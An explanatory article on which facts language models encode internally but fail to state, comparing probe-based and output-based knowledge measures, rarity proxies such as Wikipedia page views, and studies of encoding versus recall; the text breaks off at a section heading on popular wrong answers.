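# Which Facts Language Models Know Internally but Fail to State

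## How the gap is measured and what makes a fact rare

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and picks up many facts in the process, such as who wrote a novel, which company built a bus, or whom a politician married. It also gets many such facts wrong, and ordinary tests count every wrong answer as a fact the model lacks. Researchers have recently examined the activity inside these networks as they process a question and a candidate answer. This activity can often be used to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, even when the model then states a wrong one.

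The gap between what a model holds internally and what it states is wide for some facts and absent for others, and researchers disagree about where it is widest. Some think it occurs mostly with facts that training text rarely mentions. Others think it occurs when there is a more popular or more closely associated wrong answer, which the model gives instead. Some think the form of the question matters more than the fact, and others suspect that part of the pattern comes from how the gap is measured. Comparing these views requires measuring both the gap and rarity, and the different methods for each do not always agree.

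### From a question to a score

Most of this research uses closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its own parameters, without documents or search. The questions come from a database that stores each fact as a subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A template turns the subject and relation into a question, "What is the capital of France?", and the object is the answer.

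Given the question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it always gives the same answer. It can miss the answer with the highest overall probability because it picks the first token without accounting for how probable the rest of the answer will be. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, and a thousand sampled answers give a fair picture of everything the model is at all likely to say.

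Before the model outputs probabilities, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on question–answer pairs they have labelled right or wrong, without changing the language model. If the probe then separates right answers from wrong ones on new facts, the hidden state must contain the relevant information, or at least something that correlates with it.

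Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this into a definition of knowledge. For a question *q*, take the set *A* of correct answers, paraphrases included, and the set *W* of plausible wrong answers of the same type (other cities, if the question asks for a city). Let *S* be any score that one can compute from the model for a candidate answer. Then

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

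The bracket counts 1 when the correct answer scores strictly higher and 0 otherwise, so a tie is a failure. K for the fact is the average of K_q over different phrasings of the question. The stricter measure, K\*, admits no errors at all:

$$K^* = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } K = 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A score that ranks the candidates at random gets a K of about 0.5, so that value indicates no knowledge of the fact, not half-knowledge. For K\*, the chance level depends on the number of candidates. With one correct answer, it is 1 in 10 when there are nine wrong answers and 1 in 100 when there are ninety-nine.

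K resembles the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard statistic for classifiers that gives the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. AUC usually pools cases from all questions, whereas K compares only answers to the same question. A probe that merely detected easy questions could therefore have a good pooled AUC, but detecting them would not raise its K.

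The same formula serves for two kinds of score. An internal score may use hidden states; here it is the probe's output. An external score may use only the model's output probabilities, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three of these. The plainest is the probability of generating the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its *n* tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

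Each extra token shrinks the product, so long answers score lower. The length-normalised form takes the *n*-th root, $P(a \mid q)^{1/n}$, which gives a typical probability per token. Both of these measures test whether the model can produce an answer, whereas P(True) tests whether it can check one. The researchers show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability that the model replies yes.

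On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the average K of the internal score is higher than that of the best external score by a statistically significant margin. This standard is stricter than the probe–generation gap, which compares the probe only with what the model would generate.

### The Volvo B58, pair by pair

One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gekhman and colleagues print the scores that six candidate answers received with Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google:

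| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

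Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a correct answer with a wrong one. "Volvo" has a higher answer probability than "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", but a lower one than "BMW". "Volvo Buses" has the lowest probability of all. The correct answer is therefore more probable in three of the eight pairs, so K is 3/8.

Length normalisation lowers K slightly, to 2/8. "Volvo" still scores higher than "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", but "BMW Group" now scores slightly higher than "Volvo" (0.114 to 0.110). The printed values are consistent with two tokens for "Volvo" and three for "BMW Group", so the correction for length raises the wrong answer's score more. "Volvo Buses" again scores below the wrong answer in all four of its pairs.

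P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above BMW, BMW engines and Stellantis but ties it with BMW Group, and a tie does not count. It ranks "Volvo" above BMW engines and Stellantis but below BMW and BMW Group, so it orders 5 of the 8 pairs correctly. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, for 8/8, and is the only one of the four scores with a K\* of 1.

The probe's highest score is only 0.465, and "Volvo" gets 0.080. Used as a yes-or-no classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the probe would reject all six candidates. K depends only on the order of the scores, not their level. The gap also depends on which candidates are compared. If the researchers had compared only "Volvo" with "BMW engines", all four scores would have ranked the pair correctly and there would have been no gap.

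### The design and the overall result

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of three open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. These were the largest models they had the resources to run, since each question required scoring many answers. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata facts. The researchers kept four relations (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author) whose answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. That left 1,770 test questions for Llama, 1,683 for Mistral and 1,735 for Gemma. The study used one phrasing of each question to save computation, although the definition calls for several.

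Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question. On average, the sample lacked the database's own answer for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it by hand. A separate language model, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled the candidates as right or wrong. String matching would have taken less compute, but in a manual check it caught only between 19% and 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation, because it rejects paraphrases. Because one mislabelled candidate can flip K\* for a whole question, the researchers made K their main measure.

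They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. They reasoned that a probe trained on every kind of question might learn to detect whether the model knows the topic, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question. They did not test whether this happens.

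The probe had a higher K than any external score in all twelve combinations of model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. The average relative gap was 40%. It was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, which puts Mistral near 49% if the average weights the models equally. The gap also varied by relation. For some questions, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct but never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

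### Why "the largest gap" depends on the measure

The 40% gap in that result is relative. The abstract of *Inside-Out* on Google Research's website, which lists the paper under Ben David, Ofek and colleagues (2025), omits that word and gives an "average gap of 40%", which a reader could take for 40 percentage points.

Whether rare or popular facts show the larger gap can depend on how the gap is calculated. In an invented example, the best external score earns a K of 0.40 on rare facts and the probe earns 0.60, while on popular facts the figures are 0.70 and 0.95. The absolute gap is larger for the popular facts (0.25 against 0.20), but the relative gap is larger for the rare ones (50% against 36%). The probe also makes up much more of the external score's shortfall on popular facts (0.25 out of a missing 0.30, against 0.20 out of a missing 0.60). All three calculations are legitimate, so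 a claim that hidden knowledge is mostly in rare facts may be true on one and false on another. Relative gaps tend to be larger for rare facts because they divide by a smaller number.

The choice of external score matters at least as much. P(True) beat the other two external scores in every setting that Gekhman and colleagues tried, so each gap they published is between the probe and P(True). This largely explains why Llama's gap is a modest 14%. The probe beat Llama's two generation probabilities by considerably more, because Llama can often recognise a correct answer when shown one but is much worse at producing it unprompted. Llama's gap is therefore large for someone who cares about what users see, but small for someone who wants to know what only the hidden states reveal.

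The ordering of the models can even reverse with a different measure. Gemma had the widest gap in K but gained least when the researchers let the probe pick the best of each model's 1,000 sampled answers. Its accuracy rose over greedy decoding by only 4.4% (from 22.7% to 23.7% of questions), compared with 14.9% for Llama (from 22.1% to 25.4%). Picking from a sample helps only if the sample contains a correct answer, a restriction that does not apply to K.

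*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of external score. When asked whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises, a model with 0.6 billion parameters always answered "yes", so its answers had an AUC of 0.5, the same as chance. A probe reached 0.964, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no", which requires no training or internal access, reached 0.887. Most of the gap between the probe and the answers therefore came from a badly placed threshold. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over this output score shrank to 0.008.

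I think this criticism undercuts the 40% figure less than it might seem to, though I am less sure because it was tested on logical deduction with two possible replies, which is a different task from recalling a name. In any case, Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) over just two reply tokens, "correct" and "incorrect", which ranks candidates exactly as the difference between the two tokens' output scores does. A misplaced threshold therefore could not have affected their baseline. The criticism applies more strongly to studies that compare a probe's score directly with the accuracy of a model's answers.

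Such comparisons also mix two different quantities, accuracy on four-option questions and the separability of hidden states, so a difference of thirty points between them has no clear meaning. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in their own work, *LUMOS*, and respond by ranking conditions within each metric and comparing the ranks. This is safer, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap.

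### Ceilings and floors

If a model always states a fact correctly, there is no gap, whatever its hidden states contain. Gekhman and colleagues excluded such facts from their study. For about 8% of questions, every sampled answer was correct, so there was no wrong answer to pair with a correct one, and the researchers discarded those questions. They note that one could instead set K to 1. Discarding the questions doesn't weaken the evidence that hidden knowledge exists, but it matters when comparing popular and rare facts. The discarded questions presumably concern well-known facts, so leaving them out makes the gap for popular facts look larger than it is.

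At the other end are facts the model never learned, for which a fair probe should rank the candidate answers no better than chance. A gap can still appear if the probe is compared with answer probability. Suppose the correct answer never turned up in 1,000 samples and the researchers add it by hand. Answer probability will rank it near the bottom, since the wrong candidates are there because the model was likely to produce them. A probe that has no information about the fact will rank it somewhere in the middle. K is then near 0 for answer probability and near 0.5 for the probe, even though the model doesn't know the fact. P(True) doesn't have this bias, which is one more reason to prefer it as the baseline. K\* largely avoids the problem because an uninformed probe seldom ranks every pair correctly.

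Floors also make the choice of denominator matter. If a model holds 40% of a set of rare facts internally and fails to state half of those, it leaves 20% of the whole set unstated. If it holds 90% of a set of popular facts and fails to state a quarter of those, it leaves 22.5% unstated. The gap is therefore slightly larger for popular facts as a share of all facts, but twice as large for rare facts as a share of those the model holds. Averages of K over a whole test set mix these two measures. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates them with a behavioural test of which facts a model has encoded.

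### What makes a fact rare

The natural measure of a fact's rarity is how many times it appeared in a model's training text. For most models, nobody outside the developer can count this, so researchers use stand-ins, most commonly the number of visits to an entity's Wikipedia page. Earlier question sets leaned heavily towards famous subjects, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that includes page views for its entities. Calderon and colleagues also record page visits, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses monthly averages.

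Unlike page views, which measure attention, some proxies count links or recorded facts. EntityQuestions samples entities by the number of Wikipedia hyperlinks. *Beyond Questions* (2026) counts the statements about an entity in Wikidata, and *Head-to-Tail* (2023) uses either traffic, such as the citations of a scholarly article, or density, such as the number of works a scholar has written.

These proxies only partly agree. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probability that 22 models assign to the bare names of entities, a rough measure of how familiar each name is to the model. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 across models, which is good enough for sorting entities into broad bands but rather poor for placing a single fact. Proxies can also disagree widely about the same entity. *Popular Knowledge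 Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) measures an answer's popularity by how many facts in a database point to it. ESPN and Dell Technologies are well connected by that count, with fifteen or more links each, yet each occurs only once in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

How much recall varies with a given proxy also depends on the model. In *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 recalled 34% of the facts about entities in the least popular band and 47% in the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout recalled about 9% in every band.

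When training data are public, researchers can count mentions of an entity directly. Ye and colleagues searched the open training corpus of the OLMo 2 model family for exact entity names and classed entities that appear exactly once as rare. This is the cleanest definition of a long-tail fact in this literature, though they acknowledge that exact matching misses paraphrases and indirect mentions. An entity counted once may therefore appear many more times in the corpus. Searching for aliases too can produce false matches. A text may call the Buffalo Bills "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", but "Buffalo" may also mean the city. When Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) added such aliases to a string search in *LMEnt*, its precision fell as low as 27%, compared with more than 97% for a method that first links each mention to a specific entity.

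Researchers can also ask the model how popular an entity is. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compares corpus counts and page views with OLMo's estimates, given either as a score from 0 to 1,000 or as a choice between two entities.

A fact's popularity can refer to how famous its subject is, how famous its answer is, or how often the two appear together, which may be often or rarely whether or not either is famous. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) uses the third measure. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, it counts the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. It finds a strong correlation between such counts and a model's ability to answer.

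In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured all three quantities for the same questions. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language versions that cover it, and a pair's popularity by the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both entities. The table gives the medians for the questions GPT-3.5 answered correctly, then for those it got wrong.

| Question | Subject (right / wrong) | Correct answer (right / wrong) | Pair (right / wrong) |
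|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 22 / 18 | 28 / 21 | 9 / 5 |
| Who performed this song? | 10 / 7 | 64 / 31.5 | 17 / 7 |
| Where was this basketball player born? | 9 / 7 | 132 / 75 | 3 / 1 |

Within every row, each kind of popularity is higher for the questions the model got right, but the three kinds rank the rows differently. The basketball questions have the most obscure subjects, by far the most famous answers, and the rarest pairs, so whether a player's birthplace counts as a rare fact depends on which measure is used. When Ni and colleagues held the other two constant, the popularity of the pair correlated most strongly with accuracy. Results from the small models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia fit this finding. The models correctly answered 7.4% of PopQA questions overall and 66% of those whose subject and answer often occur together.

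Many studies nevertheless sort facts by the subject's popularity alone or, like *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024), by the average popularity of subject and answer. Averaging puts an obscure player from a famous city in the same band as a moderately known film by a moderately known director. These measures make it harder to settle the dispute between the two main explanations. A faint memory depends on how often the subject and answer occurred together, while crowding out also depends on how popular the wrong answers are, and a subject's page views measure neither.

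The 40% gap comes from a narrow part of this range. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* reports that, in EntityQuestions as a whole, nearly half or more of the correct answers fall below 0.1 on a popularity scale that runs up to 1. In the study by Gekhman and colleagues, greedy decoding answered only about 21% of the questions correctly, which they attribute to the obscurity of the facts. Their result shows a large gap among mostly obscure facts about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Finding out whether the gap is smaller among famous facts would require a comparison across levels of popularity.

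## The view that rarely seen facts hide the most knowledge

Earlier studies measured how often models answered questions about long-tail facts correctly, and found that they did badly. These studies include *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal and colleagues), *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues) and *Head-to-Tail* (Sun and colleagues). According to Calderon and colleagues, researchers typically attribute such results to limited capacity. On this interpretation, the models never stored the rare facts, so a wrong answer about one hides no knowledge.

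This view has a plausible mechanism. Each piece of training text adjusts the model's weights slightly. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to its share of the training text. A rare fact therefore produces few adjustments, and later adjustments from more common text often overwrite them. A model also represents more features than its hidden states have dimensions, so the features overlap, and the interference degrades the rare ones most.

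Counts of how often facts occur in training text fit this account. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares these counts with how well a model recalls the facts after 400,000 training steps. The model recalled frequent facts better in all the languages examined, and it recalled Russian facts almost perfectly if they occurred more than 1,000 times.

None of this shows that a model never stored the facts it gets wrong. Leaving aside guesses and answers worked out from other facts, accuracy is a product of two rates:

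$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{encoded}) \times P(\text{recalled} \mid \text{encoded})$$

A model with 50% accuracy may have stored half the facts and be able to state all of them, or it may have stored every fact and be able to state only half. Badhe and colleagues accept that a model may retain a fact and still fail to produce it, for example when a sampling method discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. However, such methods can only rule out answers that were already improbable, and don't explain why the right answer was improbable.

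### Measuring storage and recall separately

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Calderon and colleagues measured both rates. Their dataset, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. To build it, they had Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro pick out names, dates and other entities from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages as possible answers. The text before each entity had to narrow the answer to that entity without making it guessable. Gemini also wrote the questions and used Google Search to find any with more than one defensible answer. If any question failed this check, the researchers dropped the whole fact. Finally, they checked by hand the 237 facts for which four frontier models all failed the same question, and removed 43 as faulty.

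One of the facts concerns the Scottish band Love and Money. According to Wikipedia, three former members of Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The band is the subject of the fact because it comes first in the text, and Paterson is the object.

Two tasks test whether a model encodes this fact. In the completion task, the model receives the article up to the word "bassist" and continues the text. In the contextual task, it receives the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The researchers added the contextual task because a model trained to answer questions may continue the sentence plausibly without giving the name. The text never contains the answer in either task. The fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of them.

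Four closed-book questions then test whether the model knows the fact. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in everyday language. Two reverse questions ask for the band, again in two wordings. The model must pass all four.

To decide whether a model passes a question *q*, the researchers sampled eight answers and computed

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

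where *c* is the number of correct answers and *i* the number of incorrect ones. The model passes if *g* is above 0.5. Partly correct and evasive answers count towards neither number, so three correct answers, one incorrect one and four evasions give a pass at 0.75. When all eight answers are gradable, five must be correct. Gemini-2.5-Pro did the grading, and a grader built on OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.

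The researchers tested 13 models, ranging from Google's small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model answered with and without thinking (generating intermediate text before the answer). They turned thinking off for all encoding tasks, because a model might otherwise work out an answer it had not stored. They then used the results to sort each fact into one of five profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for three of the models.

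| Profile | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Not encoded, known only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |

Gemini-3-Pro encodes about 98% of the facts, but without thinking it fails to recall about a quarter of those. In every model, fewer than 0.5% of facts fell into a sixth combination, in which the model knows a fact without thinking but failed both encoding tasks. This figure would be higher if the encoding tasks often missed facts that the model had stored and could easily state.

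### Rare and popular facts compared

The researchers ranked the facts by visits to their Wikipedia pages between February 2023 and June 2025, then compared the bottom fifth with the top fifth, about 430 facts each. Each table cell gives the percentage for rare facts, then for popular ones. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Encodes | Recalls without thinking, of facts it encodes | Encodes but fails to recall, of all facts |
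|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95.8 / 99.3 | 61.2 / 82.5 | 37 / 17 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 94.5 / 99.5 | 63.3 / 84.7 | 35 / 15 |
| GPT-5 | 90.7 / 98.4 | 52.9 / 77.8 | 43 / 22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.4 / 88.1 | 32.5 / 56.5 | 44 / 38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49.6 / 74.2 | 24.8 / 47.3 | 37 / 39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.7 / 56.2 | 17.8 / 32.9 | 26 / 38 |

The paper's main text attributes the Gemini-3-Flash figures to Gemini-3-Pro, but this report assigns them to Gemini-3-Flash, as the paper's charts do. The mix-up makes little difference because the two models have nearly the same recall gap.

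Gemini-3-Flash encodes but fails to recall 35% of rare facts (0.945 × (1 − 0.633)) and 15% of popular facts. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because recall differs by 21 points between the two groups and, with about 430 facts in each, the sampling error on that difference is roughly six points either way.

This is the best evidence for the view that models hide the most knowledge about rarely seen facts. It also suggests that the older interpretation is wrong about what causes most long-tail errors in frontier models. Gemini-3-Pro encodes and directly recalls 59% of the rare facts and 82% of the popular ones. Encoding rare facts as reliably as popular ones would raise the 59% only to 61% if recall did not improve, while recalling them as reliably would raise it to 79% even if the model encoded no more of them.

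Calderon and colleagues attribute the result to the contexts in which the model saw the fact during training. Recall gets harder as the question differs more from those contexts. A famous fact presumably appears in so many different texts that a question with no added context will resemble some of them, whereas a rare fact may appear in only a few.

It's less clear which departures matter. In a summary on Google Research's website, Calderon and colleagues list context, phrasing and ordering. But when they compared the article's wording with everyday wording in 104 tests across the 13 models, they found no significant difference in any of them. If the explanation is right, the paragraph of related text in the encoding tasks probably helps more than the exact wording does.

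### Smaller models

The pattern weakens in the smaller Gemma models and then reverses. Gemma 3 27B encodes but fails to recall 44% of rare facts and 38% of popular ones. The two shares are about equal for the 12B model, while for the 4B model they are 26% of rare facts and 38% of popular ones. A small model stores too few rare facts to have many that it fails to recall, and the 4B model fails to encode 68% of them.

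However, all six models fail to recall a larger share of the rare facts they encode than of the popular ones. The 4B model fails to recall 82% of the rare facts it encodes and 67% of the popular ones, so which group has the larger gap depends on the denominator.

The older interpretation is therefore more accurate for small models, though still incomplete. Gemma 3 4B encodes and recalls 5.6% of all rare facts and 18.5% of all popular ones. Raising only the encoding rate for rare facts to the rate for popular facts would increase the 5.6% to 10.0%, and raising only the recall rate would increase it to 10.4%. Encoding and recall contribute about equally to the gap in this model.

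### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models couldn't recall directly, but at most about a fifth of the facts they hadn't encoded.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so some are right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for example by reasoning that a Manchester band probably played its first concert at a well-known club there. Or it might produce related text that prompts recall of the stored answer, as the opening paragraph does in the encoding tasks.

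Variety alone is a poor explanation. Rising from zero to two correct answers in eight would not be enough to pass a question, and more than 10% of facts became known only with thinking even when the researchers raised the pass mark to 0.99. If thinking helped through inference, it should also have helped with facts the model had not encoded, but it seldom did. The researchers concede that a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The comparison also rests on few cases in the strongest models, since Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts. Prompted recall is the most likely of the three explanations, but the evidence for it is indirect.

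Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded rare facts by 20.1 points, to 81.3%, and its recall of encoded popular facts by 11.3 points, to 93.8%. This narrowed the gap in recall from 21.4 points to 12.5. The researchers conclude that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest.

Thinking widens the relative gap between rare and popular facts, however, if one counts the facts that remain unrecalled. Without thinking, the model fails to recall 38.8% of encoded rare facts and 17.5% of encoded popular ones, a ratio of 2.2. With thinking, it fails to recall 18.7% and 6.2%, a ratio of 3.0. As shares of all facts, these failures drop from 37% to 18% for rare facts and from 17% to 6% for popular ones. Thinking therefore recovers about half of the unrecalled rare facts and nearly two-thirds of the unrecalled popular ones. Rare facts gain more percentage points because more of them were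 unrecalled without thinking.

The same holds for the four other models charted in the paper's main text. In GPT-5, for example, the ratio rises from 2.1 to 3.3. The exact values are uncertain, because Gemini-3-Pro's 6.2% amounts to only about 26 popular facts. The method also slightly understates failure rates with thinking, because it counts a fact as recovered if the model knows it in either mode, and thinking occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one. In the Gemma models and GPT-4.1-mini, thinking did not narrow the gap even in percentage points.

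Thinking reduces the number of facts that strong models can't state, but a larger proportion of the remaining facts are rare. This mildly supports the view that hidden knowledge lies in rare facts.

### Different pass rules for encoding and knowledge

The contrast between a narrow encoding gap and a wide recall gap depends partly on the scoring. A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds in at least one of two attempts, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it succeeds in all four. Accepting any one success shrinks small differences, while requiring several widens them.

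Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's success on each question is independent of its success on the others. Then Gemini-3-Flash would need to pass about 89% of individual questions on rare facts and 96% on popular ones to produce its reported recall rates:

$$0.892^4 \approx 0.633 \qquad 0.959^4 \approx 0.846$$

Now apply the same two pass rates to the encoding tasks, where one success in two is enough:

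$$1 - (1-0.892)^2 \approx 0.988 \qquad 1 - (1-0.959)^2 \approx 0.998$$

A difference of seven points per question becomes a difference of one point in encoding and 21 points in recall. The results would appear to show a severe recall problem, even though the model would be no worse at closed-book questions than at the encoding tasks.

In practice, questions about the same fact are not independent. A model that fails one wording will often fail the other, which brings the gap per question closer to the reported 21 points. If all four questions always succeeded or failed together, the gap would be exactly 21. The true figure is between seven and 21, so popular facts keep an advantage, though possibly a much smaller one than reported. The researchers varied the pass mark and found that encoding stayed near its ceiling and recall failures remained common, but they did not change the rules requiring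 one success in two and four in four.

Measuring the effect of rarity by ratios instead of percentage points also gives a different impression. Gemma 3 27B fails to encode 34.6% of rare facts and 11.9% of popular ones, a ratio of 2.9. Of the facts it encodes, it fails to recall 67.5% of the rare ones and 43.5% of the popular ones, a ratio of 1.6. By this measure, rarity harms storage more than recall. The encoding ratio is even higher in the frontier models, but it depends on a handful of popular facts that they failed to encode. By either measure, most of the frontier models' errors on rare facts concern facts they encode.

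### Direct questions alone

Both encoding tasks ask for the object, such as Bobby Paterson, but the knowledge test also includes reverse questions, which ask for the subject. The subject is often the title of the Wikipedia page, so the model must produce an obscure name for a page with few visitors and a famous one for a popular page. Some of the gap between rare and popular facts could therefore come from the difficulty of producing an unfamiliar name, even if the model can easily recall what it knows about that name when the question supplies it.

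A comparison using only direct questions would remove this difference, but Calderon and colleagues do not break down their direct-question results by popularity. As a rough estimate from their totals, Gemini-3-Pro fails only on reverse questions for about half of the encoded facts it fails to recall. If that proportion is the same for rare and popular facts, the model fails direct questions on about 19% of encoded rare facts and 9% of popular ones. The gap would then be about 11 points instead of 21, with the ratio unchanged. If the extra failures on rare facts are mostly on reverse questions, the gap on direct questions is smaller, and the published totals don't rule out a gap close to zero.

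These facts may also be less rare than they seem. All of them come from Wikipedia, which the researchers chose partly because developers are likely to prioritise it in training. If a developer used several copies of Wikipedia, even a fact on a seldom-visited page may have appeared many times in the training text. The very high encoding rates therefore may not extend to facts that occur once on an obscure website. Calderon and colleagues expect that counting how often a fact occurs more directly would strengthen the trends they found. They could be right about the recall gap, but a more direct count would probably also widen the encoding gap, which would bring the results for frontier models closer to the older interpretation.

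### A weaker link in an earlier study

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, had already examined errors on facts that a model demonstrably knows. They wrote several prompts for each fact in CounterFact, a dataset of subjects, relations and objects, for a total of more than 30,000 prompts. They then looked for facts on which Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, answered one prompt correctly and another wrongly. For example, the model correctly answered "mathematics" when asked to complete a sentence about Isaac Barrow's expertise, but when asked what his professional field was, it replied that this was unclear.

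The researchers estimated each subject's popularity from a year of Wikipedia page views and sorted 200 errors into wrong entities, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies. They found no significant relationship between error type and popularity. For instance, wrong entities made up just over half of the errors in each of four popularity bands, which ranged from under 10,000 views to over a million.

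This result concerns the kind of error, not how often errors occur, so it doesn't contradict Calderon and colleagues. Each band contains between 50 and 52 errors, which suggests that the researchers sampled about the same number from each. Such a sample can't show whether rare facts produce more errors. Jiang and colleagues tested that separately, using facts they could query in four ways, and found a weak correlation between lower popularity and more errors, which is the same direction that Calderon and colleagues found.

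The two sets of results may not differ much in the strength of the link between popularity and recall either. A 21-point difference between two groups corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.24 between belonging to the popular group and being recalled, which many researchers would call weak. Including the middle three-fifths of the facts would probably lower it. Popularity can clearly shift the average failure rate while leaving most of the variation between individual facts unexplained, and both sets of results are consistent with this.

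Every prompt that Jiang and colleagues used in the earlier study asked for the object, so their weak correlation comes from direct questions alone. This fits the possibility that the gap shrinks when the model doesn't have to produce an obscure subject's name, as reverse questions require. It is only a hint, though, because the study used a single older model and a different test of knowledge, which counted a fact as known after one correct answer. Some of CounterFact's relations, such as a player's position, have so few possible answers that a guess will sometimes succeed. Guessing should be more common for rare facts and produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, so it would tend to exaggerate the correlation.

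### Encoded facts and hidden states

Calderon and colleagues studied the model's output and did not probe its hidden states. They show that a model can produce a fact after reading the text that originally preceded it, and they suggest that apparent hidden knowledge may often consist of such facts, which a suitable prompt can bring out. A probe might not detect them. The probe used by Gekhman and colleagues read the hidden states produced by a bare question and a candidate answer. If a bare question does not activate a stored fact at all, those states may contain no sign of it until the candidate answer appears, and perhaps not even then.

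A high rate of recall failure on rare facts therefore doesn't imply a wide probe–generation gap on them. A probe might do no better than chance on the rare facts that the model can state only when given a paragraph of context. One could test this by training a probe on the Gemma 3 models, whose weights are public, and comparing its K across popularity groups on facts that the models encode but fail to recall.

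Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence about what happens inside a model when recall fails. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers to show which tokens each layer ranks highest. When the model went on to answer correctly, the right answer's first token, at the layer where it did best, ranked first in 78% of cases on average and in the top five in 93%. When the model answered wrongly, the figures were 31% and 57%.

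In most of the failures, the right answer did not rank first in any layer before the output layer. This would be expected if the question had not activated the stored fact, although a trained probe can detect information that the logit lens misses. In other failures, the model retrieved the fact, and the right answer was about as strong in the middle layers as when the model answered correctly, but later layers suppressed it.

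## The view that popular wrong answers crowd out known facts

In some of the failures that Jiang and colleagues examined, later layers suppressed the right answer, which a faint memory does not explain. A second view of hidden knowledge is that another answer displaces the right one. A question about a film's director also activates the names of the film's producer, its star and better-known directors of similar films. The model then states whichever name has the strongest association, even if it has stored the right one. Gemma-2-9B may have made this kind of error when it named BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58.

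If rarity is the cause, a model's ability to state a fact depends on how often the fact occurred in training text, but if crowding out is the cause, it depends on how often the fact occurred relative to competing wrong answers. In the second case, a model could fail to state a fairly common fact because a wrong answer was even more common, but would still be able to state an obscure fact that had no competing wrong answers.

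### How one answer beats another

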